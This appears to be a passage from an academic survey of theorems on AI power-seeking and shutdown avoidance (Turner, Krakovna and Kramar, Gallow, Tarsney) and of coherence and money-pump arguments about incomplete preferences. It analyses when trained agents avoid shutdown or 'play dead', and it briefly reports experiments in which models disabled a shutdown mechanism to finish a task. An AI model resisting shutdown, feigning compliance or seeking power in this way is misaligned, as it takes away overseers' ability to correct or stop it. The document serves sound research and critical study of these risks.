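The result depends on what the parameters describe. The player starts with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If the parameters assign a reward to each first move, an agent that takes the best-rewarded move does something other than climb down in at least four fifths of each orbit. If every move except climbing down were fatal, most rewards for moves would lead the agent to its death, but most rewards for what later appears on the screen would lead it to climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that are retargetable only over moves less worrying but also less useful.

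They therefore consider rewards for what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the player can see other rooms and carry more combinations of items. For an agent that reaches the best-rewarded screen, $n$ is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If 50 times as many screens required leaving as didn't, the agent would stay in the first room in at most one case in 51.

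Training changes the argument, because an algorithm can learn only from rewards it finds. No reward function can make DQN, an algorithm from 2015, leave the first room, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If items have different positive values, it will stay in the first room only if a key has a higher value than a sword, and swapping those two values makes it leave. They expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more widely, to be even more retargetable.

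From this they conjecture that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and so tend more strongly to seek power. The theorem doesn't require an optimal agent, but it applies to trained agents only if they are competent enough to reach the outcomes in question.

### Goals that fit the training data

Designers don't choose reward functions at random from an orbit, and an agent may learn a goal other than the one they rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals in the *training-compatible goal set*, those for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's experience. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored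 it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent enters a situation that it never met in training and can either shut down or continue. It collects the reward for shutting down only once, but if it continues, it can keep returning to another state and collect that state's reward many times. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can stay in the other state from the next step onwards, continuing is worth 10 times that state's reward. With a reward of 5 for shutting down and 0.4 for the other state, shutting down is worth 5 and continuing is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 0.4 and continuing is worth 50, so the agent continues. The swapped rewards fit the training data exactly as well as the original ones, because neither state occurred in training.

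If there are $n$ such states to swap with, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine of them, the proportion is 90%. Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions that they would like others to relax:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Every goal in the training-compatible set is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
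- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to later rewards.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state that it visited in training.

The condition on negative rewards matters because an optimal agent would shut down as soon as it could if every state except shutdown had a negative reward. The proof also requires the agent to act optimally for whatever goal it has learned, though this isn't on the list of conditions. Krakovna and Kramar thus brought back the assumption that Turner and Tadepalli had removed, but gained a result about goals that training could produce.

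Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, start instead with an agent known to shut down in one environment and ask whether it still does so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal reaches a shutdown state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal does so in fewer than $N+1$ steps, unless it "plays dead". A policy plays dead if it enters a state that has almost the same rewards and dynamics as shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down.

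Their other theorem doesn't assume an optimal agent. It treats a language model as a fixed policy whose actions are the words or word fragments it produces, and limits how much the probability of shutting down can fall when the inputs change slightly. It can't be used to predict whether a new model will seek power, but developers could use it to extend a test's results to similar conditions. Gunter and colleagues count an agent as safe even if it resists for a while, as long as it shuts down in the end.

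### Are all permutations equally relevant?

All the theorems about tendencies rely on counting the members of an orbit. Turner and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to occur in practice, and noted that designers try to specify good reward functions. In the Pac-Man table, survival wins in four of the six rows and the ghost is on top in the other two. If designers or training produced one of those two rows nine times out of ten, Pac-Man would usually die. The theorem would still be true, but it would not help predict what he does.

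In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the counting also depends on how one describes the environment. He replaces the shutdown state in the eight-state example with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move freely and do only harmless things, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, everything possible in either room has a counterpart in it, so by Turner and colleagues' own theorem most reward functions favor going there. If that conclusion is right, dangerous agents could easily be made harmless by giving them access to a Dreamland. One could object that a clever agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then one can no longer use the number of states to argue that agents avoid shutdown.

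The same method can reverse the Pac-Man result. If the "game over" screen comes in four colors and each color counts as a separate outcome, four of the six outcomes are deaths, and death is best in two thirds of the permutations. A defender of the theorems can plausibly reply that the colors are a trick, whereas the world outside the shutdown state contains more things that a goal might be about. But that is a claim about which differences matter to the goals of trained agents, and permuting rewards can't establish it.

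Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. In 18 of the 24 permutations of his values, one of the three crimes ranks first. Adding more possible crimes would raise this proportion without making him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He expects a superintelligent agent with reasonable training data to learn decent values too. As evidence that even current models understand such values, he reports that GPT-4o refused to give everybody tumors to speed up cancer research. But what a model says in conversation is weak evidence of what it will do, as illustrated by the experiments in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. His objection to counting permutations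 doesn't depend on his expectation that AI will learn decent values.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem answers part of the objection by excluding goals that conflict with training. But it treats the remaining goals as equally likely, which assumes that training gives no information about how an agent will value states it has not yet seen. The CoinRun agent suggests that this assumption is wrong. It ran to the end of new levels because it had learned to value a feature of the old ones.

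A further objection is that an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claims that agents will pursue it and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank. The theorems are about keeping options open, which an agent could do in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and said that they did not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

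### Random desires without orbits

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He assigns a value to each complete way the world could turn out, including what the agent does. The values are independent, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same mean. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options in a single decision. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds three biases.

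The agent favors choices that leave less to chance. Suppose one option guarantees one outcome, another is a coin toss between two outcomes, and a third is an even lottery over four, with all seven outcomes different. A lottery's expected value is an average of several random values, so it is less likely to be extremely high. If the values are normally distributed with the same spread, the three options have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance, respectively, of being the best.

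The agent also favors choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose it can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, which become available one per day. It takes today's prize only if that is the best of the five, which happens one time in five if the values all have the same distribution. Finally, the agent tends to keep its desires. If it would choose between $a$ and $b$ with its present desires but would certainly take $a$ with new ones, keeping its present desires gives it the better of two random values instead of one, so under the same assumption it keeps them two times in three.

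Gallow does not think these biases amount to a drive for survival. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it survives the roulette, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so a bias towards having more choices later makes the agent more likely to risk its life. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

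When Gallow published a draft, readers objected to his measure of random desires. Under that measure, how much an agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values an almost identical one, but real goals presumably give similar worlds similar values. One reader proposed an agent that can spend its first step improving its technology so that each later action changes the world more. Gallow answered that there might be more plans of this kind but that they would also be less predictable, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. The reader then suggested a version in which everything is predictable and the number of actions stays the same, and still expected most agents to improve their technology first. This seems right if similar worlds have similar values, because larger changes give the agent a wider range of values to choose from. But if all values are independent,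 the agent gains nothing by swapping the worlds it can reach for the same number of more distant ones. Gallow's measure is therefore as open to question as counting permutations, and another reader argued that the only measure that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces.

### Power as a larger set of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a version of the claim with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, and the agent's utility can depend on the final outcome in any way. The agents in the earlier theorems instead add up rewards along the way. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which Tarsney calls a *lottery*. The more lotteries an agent can bring about, the more power it has.

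Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more. An expected utility maximizer can never do worse in the first position, and with some utility functions it does strictly better. Now suppose the larger set also surrounds the smaller one, meaning that the agent could take any lottery in the smaller set, move a little probability from any outcome that has some to any other outcome, and still have a lottery in the larger set. Then every expected utility maximizer strictly prefers the larger set, unless it values all outcomes equally. Money or computing power might have this effect if it raised the chance of success at everything.

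The objections to counting don't apply to these two results. They hold because the options in one position *include* those in the other, so nobody has to decide whether permuted goals are equally likely. Tarsney uses them to argue that survival usually increases an agent's power, assuming that a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. He derives the value of free information in the same way. But real choices rarely fit this pattern, since most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

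To compare more options, Tarsney also allows one set to contain a permuted copy of another. This requires him to assume, as Turner and colleagues did, that permuted goals are equally likely. Even with this assumption, he proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, with four outcomes, an agent in one position can rule out any one of them and get the other three with equal probability. In the other position, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

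| Agent's values | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that gives it a better chance of the best outcome. We can't predict which position a random agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent training is more likely to produce.

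The exception is an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such a position is attractive under almost any utility function, and an agent might take large risks to reach it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world where many agents hold one another in check. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if everyone in a group ordering a pizza would accept any member's suggestion, each member has absolute power over the toppings.

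Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He is skeptical of the usual argument for this assumption, that agents who don't maximize expected utility would accept sure losses. The next case covers that argument. He also sets aside agents that are averse to power-seeking in itself.

### What nobody has yet settled by experiment

In 2022 Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximize reward, because reward is a signal that changes the agent's network and need not become the agent's goal. He has since said that the 2019 paper is badly mistaken on this point, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. He still likes the mathematics of both papers, but prefers the one on retargetability because it might apply to realistic agents.

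Researchers could measure whether it does apply. In Montezuma's Revenge, they could train an algorithm on each of the 24 ways of assigning four different values to the four kinds of item, and record how often the resulting agent leaves the first room. Turner and Tadepalli inferred the difference between DQN and Go-Explore from how well each explores, without running this experiment. Krakovna and Kramar's paper is also purely theoretical. For a language model, researchers would first have to decide what to permute, since its developers don't specify its goals as a list of numbers attached to outcomes. They would also need to know how often training produces each kind of goal, which they can't learn by counting permutations.

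## Money-pump arguments without complete preferences

Tarsney's agents maximize expected utility, as do those in many of the other power-seeking theorems. The usual reason for expecting capable AI systems to do the same combines a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s with an argument that anyone can lead an agent into a sure loss if it breaks the theorem's conditions. Completeness, which Benavoli and colleagues dropped for the human in the off-switch game, is the hardest of those conditions to defend.

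### The theorem and the argument built on it

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries over outcomes. Write $A \succeq B$ if the agent likes $A$ at least as much as $B$. The agent strictly prefers $A$, written $A \succ B$, if $A \succeq B$ but not $B \succeq A$, and it is indifferent if both hold. Let $pA + (1-p)C$ be the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and otherwise $C$. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists the four axioms:

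1. *Completeness*: for any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$, or both.
2. *Transitivity*: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
3. *Continuity*: if $A \succ B \succ C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, for which $pA + (1-p)C \succ B \succ qA + (1-q)C$.
4. *Independence*: if $A \succ B$, then $pA + (1-p)C \succ pB + (1-p)C$ for every $C$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

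Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $U$, giving each outcome a number, such that

$$A \succeq B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_A[U] \geq \mathbb{E}_B[U].$$

To see where $U$ comes from, suppose the best outcome is a house, the worst is nothing, and a car is in between. Let $U$ be 1 for the house and 0 for nothing. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent between the car and some particular chance of the house. If that chance is 30%, $U$ is 0.3 for the car. By independence, we can replace the car with a 30% chance of the house inside any larger lottery. A lottery with a 20% chance of the house and a 50% chance of the car is therefore as good as a 35% chance of the house. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the house in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

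Trades and losses come from a separate argument, not from the theorem. Omohundro sketched this argument in 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. They argued that if an agent violates an axiom, someone can offer it a *money pump*, a series of trades that it finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. They concluded that capable systems won't accept sure losses, so they will satisfy the axioms and behave like expected utility maximizers.

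The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. It prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with $C$, it pays a cent for $B$, a cent for $A$ and a cent for $C$, so it has $C$ again and three cents less. If the agent knew about all three offers, and refusing one ended the series, it could escape by stopping at $B$, which it prefers to ending up with $C$. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents with this foresight.

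### When neither option is better

An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it prefers neither but isn't indifferent between them. Suppose a lawyer who earns \$100,000 a year could become a violinist in an orchestra. She has no preference between the two careers, and an extra \$1,000 for the legal job wouldn't give her one. If she were indifferent, even an extra dollar would make her prefer the legal job. Call the legal job $A$, the same job at \$99,000 $A^-$, and the orchestra $B$. She prefers $A$ to $A^-$ but has a preferential gap between each of them and $B$.

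Many people would not call incomplete preferences irrational. The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that, of all the axioms of utility theory, "the completeness axiom is perhaps the most ..." (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He doubted both that people's preferences satisfy the axiom and that rationality requires them to.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997. The lawyer doesn't prefer $A$ to $B$, so she may swap $A$ for $B$. She doesn't prefer $B$ to $A^-$ either, so she may later swap $B$ for $A^-$. If she makes both swaps, she is back in her old job on \$1,000 less, although she could have kept $A$. But she could refuse either swap without acting against her preferences, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences had to trade to get what it preferred.

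Johan Gustafsson defends this pump in a 2022 book, where he argues that rational preferences must be complete. He assumes that the lawyer knows in advance which swaps she will be offered, and that a rational agent can't reach a sure loss through choices that are each permissible. He also assumes *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen afterwards. So when the lawyer, now a violinist, considers $A^-$, it must not matter that she once had $A$.

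### Refusing anything worse than an option turned down earlier

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The lawyer turned down $A$ when she joined the orchestra, so she refuses $A^-$ and stays with $B$. She may still take either career, but she can't end up in the old job on lower pay.

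If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the rule never forces it to take the less preferred of two options. Suppose the agent has turned down $X$, so the rule forbids the worse option $Y$, and the only alternative is $Z$, which the agent likes less than $Y$. By transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$, so the rule forbids $Z$ too. The rule could still forbid every option on offer. An agent that knows the trades in advance can avoid this by never taking a path where every outcome is worse than something it could have had.

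An agent without that knowledge may have to break the rule. If the orchestra unexpectedly closes and the lawyer can choose only between her old job at \$99,000 and at \$98,000, the rule forbids both, and she ends up worse off than if she had stayed. She made this mistake because she didn't know about the closure, and someone with complete preferences could have made it too. Thornley has since become less confident that predictions of how advanced AI will behave should assume foreknowledge.

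Unlike an expected utility maximizer, an agent following the rule also needs a record of the options it has turned down, though it can delete any that are worse than another on the list. If the lawyer could compare jobs only within a profession, she would need to remember one salary for each profession. A shopper who has turned down many combinations of apples and oranges might need a much longer list, because a combination with more apples and fewer oranges doesn't replace one with fewer apples and more oranges.

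Its choices also depend on the past. Two violinists with identical preferences receive the same offer of $A^-$. The one who gave up $A$ must refuse, and the other, who has always played in the orchestra, may accept. This violates decision-tree separability, so anyone who accepts that principle will reject the rule. But the principle is hard to use to predict what AI systems will do, because engineers can build a system that records what it has turned down, whether or not philosophers regard its choices as rational.

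### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley also disputed alignment researchers' frequent claim that *coherence theorems* prove that agents either maximize expected utility or are liable to choose strategies worse than others available to them. He examined the theorems they cited and found none that proved this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms and doesn't show that violating them leads to losses. Dutch book arguments, like the one about betting prices in the case on logical omniscience, constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences.

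The *complete class theorem* comes closest. Suppose an agent observes something about the world and then acts. Roughly, according to the theorem, the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible states of the world exactly when no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. But the theorem assumes that a single number measures the result in each state, and an agent with gaps in its preferences has no such number.

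One critic replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name, for every pair of possible worlds, the amount it would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip loses it money, then an agent that would pay to move from $w_1$ to $w_2$ and from $w_2$ to $w_3$ must demand payment to return to $w_1$. This is a theorem about money pumps, but its conclusion is much weaker than expected utility maximization. The critic also acknowledged that an agent that can name a price for every move already has complete preferences. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether omitting completeness from an informal summary had been a serious error.

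Another critic pointed out that a rock can't be exploited either, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and avoids every sure loss without maximizing expected utility. Thornley offered an arbitrarily powerful agent that has the lawyer's preferences and follows the refusal rule. He answered the objection that such an agent is almost an expected utility maximizer by arguing that it can have any number of gaps in its preferences and may then behave quite differently.

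The discussion also produced a test of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ but has a gap between $A$ and $C$. It might take $C$ instead of $A$, pay a cent to exchange $C$ for $B$ and another cent to exchange $B$ for $A$, and end up with $A$ and two cents less. An agent that foresees this will choose $A$ at the start, even if $A$ then costs a cent, in effect paying to avoid offers that it could refuse later. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, although the agent never ends up with something worse than another option it could have had.

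### A set of utility functions

If we drop completeness but keep the other axioms, a different theorem replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Aumann took the first step in 1962 by showing that, under suitable conditions, there is still a function $U$ whose expected value is higher for one option than another whenever the agent strictly prefers the first. But a single function ranks every pair of options, so it can't show which pairs the agent's preferences leave unranked.

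In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a *set* of functions can. If preferences are transitive, independent and continuous in a suitable sense, there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

$$A \succeq B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}_A[u] \geq \mathbb{E}_B[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The agent has a gap wherever the functions disagree. If the functions in the set differ only in scale, the result is the original theorem.

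When there are finitely many outcomes, the core of the proof is geometric. A lottery is a list of probabilities, so subtracting one lottery from another gives a direction. Independence implies that whether a change is an improvement depends only on its direction, not on the lottery the agent starts with. The directions of improvement form a convex cone, which continuity makes closed. Every closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. Completeness would widen the cone to a single half-space, leaving only one utility function.

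In the earlier example, suppose the agent prefers the car to any chance of the house below 30%, prefers any chance above 70% to the car, and has a preferential gap for chances in between. The set $\mathcal{U}$ then contains every utility function that assigns 1 to the house, 0 to getting nothing, and a number from 0.3 to 0.7 to the car.

An agent's beliefs can be incomplete as well as its values. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), dropped completeness from a version of expected utility theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. A convex set of expected utilities then represents those preferences, and the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Zaffalon and Miranda, in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), found that the usual continuity axiom also had to be weakened, because it ruled out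 an agent with no information. Appel and Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents also have sets of probability distributions, but they rank every option by its worst case, so their preferences are complete. They give up independence instead.

### Does the agent end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences do worse than they could, and will tend to complete their preferences. They model such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. The members can do better by agreeing in advance to accept some changes that one of them would otherwise block.

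For example, a shopper wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. A coin toss decides which offer she gets. On heads, she can trade two oranges for four apples, and on tails, she can trade two apples for four oranges. If she rejects any trade that leaves her with less of either fruit, she refuses both offers. But accepting whichever offer comes up would gain her one apple and one orange on average.

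| Policy | Expected gain in apples | Expected gain in oranges | Weight on apples that makes it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | None |
| Accept only on heads | 2 | −1 | Above 2/3 |
| Accept only on tails | −1 | 2 | Below 1/3 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |

In the last column, each apple is worth $w$ and each orange is worth $1-w$. Every policy except refusing both is best for some range of $w$. So unless she refuses both, which is worse on both counts, she will act like someone with a settled exchange rate.

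In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) accepts that the agent should avoid such losses but denies that its gaps then disappear. Under his choice rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and picks any of them that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. In the table, the rule excludes only the first policy, so the committee's loss comes from the vetoes and not from the gaps.

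Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem earlier, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. Petersen replied that we can't tell from a single choice which other choices were permissible. If the lawyer repeatedly faces a fresh choice among $A$, $A^-$ and $B$, she may take $A$ on some days and $B$ on others, but never $A^-$. Someone indifferent between $A$ and $B$ would do the same, but if the choice were between $A^-$ and $B$, that person would always take $B$, while the lawyer might take either.

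Both are right about different things. An agent that avoids losses will often look as if it has complete preferences within one set of foreseen choices, but an observer who sees many separate sets of choices can detect the gaps in its preferences. Which matters more depends on the use. Wentworth was concerned with plans to use these gaps to make an agent accept shutdown, which a later case covers.

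Exceptions arise even within a single choice. Suppose the shopper can have three apples, three oranges or one of each, and can't toss a coin to decide. She may take one of each, since neither alternative gives her more of both fruits. But no value of $w$ makes that option best, because it is worth 1 and one of the others is always worth at least 1.5.

New options can narrow the agent's choices further. If the violinist has turned down $A$ and is then unexpectedly offered $A^-$, her earlier refusal settles a choice that would otherwise have been open. Petersen calls this effect *trammelling* and proves a limit on it. Suppose that options fall into classes, such as professions, and that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. However many new offers appear, the agent may still choose freely among the best options from each class, so with five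 professions, at least five jobs remain open.

This limit depends on the classes being entirely separate, and for most realistic preferences they aren't. The lawyer can't compare $A$ with the orchestra, but she can compare $A$ with the same job at a million dollars, and she might prefer that job to the orchestra. The shopper can compare every combination of fruit with some larger one. Petersen's bound doesn't determine how far a long history of choices fills the gaps in these agents' preferences.

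### Incompleteness against independence

The coin toss also shows that gaps conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose the shopper can buy a ticket that, with equal probability, trades two of her oranges for four apples or two of her apples for four oranges. On average she gains one of each, and she prefers that to her current fruit. But she doesn't prefer either of the possible results to what she has now.

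Lederman turns the second thought into an axiom called *Negative Dominance*. If an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. For complete preferences, this is a very weak requirement that every plausible decision theory satisfies. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences have gaps like the shopper's.

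The proof assumes she is risk-neutral when only one kind of fruit is at stake. Here $(x, y)$ means a gain of $x$ apples and $y$ oranges.

1. An even chance of $(4,0)$ or $(-4,0)$ is as good to her as nothing, and so is an even chance of $(0,4)$ or $(0,-4)$. By independence, a lottery that gives each of the four with probability 1/4 is also as good as nothing.
2. Replace $(-4,0)$ with $(-4,4)$, and $(0,-4)$ with $(4,-4)$. Both changes are improvements, so by independence the new lottery is better than nothing.
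3. An even chance of $(0,4)$ or $(-4,4)$ is as good as $(-2,4)$. An even chance of $(4,0)$ or $(4,-4)$ is as good as $(4,-2)$.
4. By independence again, an even chance of $(-2,4)$ or $(4,-2)$ is better than nothing. Since she prefers neither outcome to nothing, this contradicts Negative Dominance.

The contradiction remains even if the shopper accepts some trade-offs, so that enough extra apples can make up for a lost orange. It also follows from a weaker set of assumptions that allows her to be averse to risk. Representing preferences by a set of utility functions implies independence, so anyone who accepts Negative Dominance and preference gaps like these must give up that representation. Lederman constructs a consistent alternative that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens independence.

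This affects Wentworth and Lorell's argument too. Accepting both offers in their kind of agreement gives the shopper this ticket, so under Negative Dominance she doesn't prefer the agreement to refusing everything. But the argument can still apply if there are many offers. Over a thousand independent coin tosses, accepting everything gains her about 1,000 of each fruit, with a standard deviation of about 95. Almost every possible result is better than nothing, so Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the whole series even though she doesn't prefer any single ticket.

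Another conflict arises when the agent doesn't know which option is where. A coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes gets the legal job and which gets the orchestra job, and someone then adds \$1,000 to the salary in the left one. However the coin landed, the lawyer doesn't prefer the job in the left envelope to the one in the right, because an extra \$1,000 isn't enough to make her prefer either career to the other. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of each career, with more money. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she is rationally required to prefer it. Negative Dominance permits this preference, since each career with the extra \$1,000 is better than the same career without it.

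### Whether AI systems would avoid money pumps

Even a successful money pump for completeness would not prove that AI systems will maximize expected utility. Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid a one in a billion chance of some terrible outcome, and the same cent to avoid a chance a million times smaller, which may be unwise but isn't a sure loss.

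Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every weakness that a pump could exploit. Suppose a company board of three people votes between plans $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Alice ranks them $Z, X, Y$, Bob $X, Y, Z$ and Carol $Y, Z, X$. A majority then prefers $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ to $Z$ and $Z$ to $X$, yet companies under heavy commercial pressure still decide by majority vote. An exploiter would need to know about the weakness and have the right goods to trade, and lying is usually easier. Satisfying the axioms exactly can also take an impractical amount of computation. He concludes that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations they often meet, without making them full expected utility maximizers.

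Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. He uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose and wants a model that predicts behavior, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, draw on Thornley, Bales and Petersen to argue that rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility. They propose designing tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally and don't fit any single utility function. People who still expect agents to maximize expected utility can accept that such designs are possible. They argue that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build a similarly capable agent with complete preferences, which would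 often be simpler because it needs no special rule about past choices. Whether training favors the simpler design is a separate question from whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

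## Coherence arguments without a fixed set of outcomes

The lawyer who trades her way back to her old job at a salary \$1,000 lower has made a loss only if we describe each job by its salary and ignore how she came to hold it. If she enjoyed her time in the orchestra, it may have been worth the \$1,000. Every coherence theorem takes a list of outcomes as given, and its axioms restrict only how the agent ranks lotteries over that list. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an outcome can be anything, such as a piece of fruit, the state of the world at midnight or the whole history of the universe. The theorem also assumes that the list is complete from the start, so the agent never discovers an outcome it hadn't considered.

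### The same fruit, described more finely

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. As in the standard money pump, the agent will pay a penny for each swap from apple to quince, quince to pear and pear back to apple.

Now let each outcome include what the agent turned down. The three fruits become six outcomes, and the agent has these preferences:

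- an apple instead of a pear over a pear instead of an apple
- a pear instead of a quince over a quince instead of a pear
- a quince instead of an apple over an apple instead of a quince

No outcome appears twice, so there is no cycle. A utility function that gives 1 to the first outcome in each line and 0 to the second fits all three preferences. If that difference in utility is worth more than a penny, the agent has bought three swaps that it likes.

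In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took this to its limit by letting utility depend on the whole history. Take any policy, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Over 100 steps the policy scores 100, and an agent that departs from it scores at most 99. If the agent's actions can end the run early, the agent might gain by departing once to keep the run going. Scoring every step after the first departure as 0 removes this incentive. Any behavior therefore maximizes some utility function.

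A robot that only twitches until it breaks down is an expected utility maximizer in this sense. But a robot trying to twitch as many times as possible would guard its power supply and collect spare parts. The theorem applies to both robots, so it can't show that a capable system will behave like the second. Shah also pointed out that most of the axioms are about lotteries. In a world without chance, they require little more than a transitive ranking, and it would be strange if transitivity alone made a machine dangerous. He still thought that people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

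### Resources and end states

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that they never had such utility functions in mind. Suppose utility may depend only on which fruit the agent holds at the end and how many pennies it has left. If it starts with $m$ pennies, its three purchases imply

$$U(\text{apple}, m) < U(\text{quince}, m-1) < U(\text{pear}, m-2) < U(\text{apple}, m-3).$$

This is still consistent, because the agent might like having fewer pennies. AI Impacts mentions that an agent might conclude that losing money is good, since it amounts to a series of good trades. There is a contradiction only if we also assume that the agent prefers more pennies when it has the same fruit.

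The argument therefore needs a resource that the agent would rather not waste. Defenders answer that limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and a biologist who assumes that it uses this energy efficiently can make testable predictions. Shah agreed that coherence theorems have content once someone has specified the system and its resources, but he objected to arguments that go straight from "intelligent" to "dangerous". Both sides can be right, because any claim about what the agent counts as a resource is already a claim about its goals.

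Restricting utility to end states also rules out some sensible preferences. For example, an agent might be willing to buy an apple but never to steal one, and no function of its final holdings can express that preference.

Another reply is that training would tend to eliminate an agent that kept spending money to end up back where it started, because reinforcement learning usually scores agents on results. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how developers train AI systems, and it would not apply to a system trained to follow a fixed procedure.

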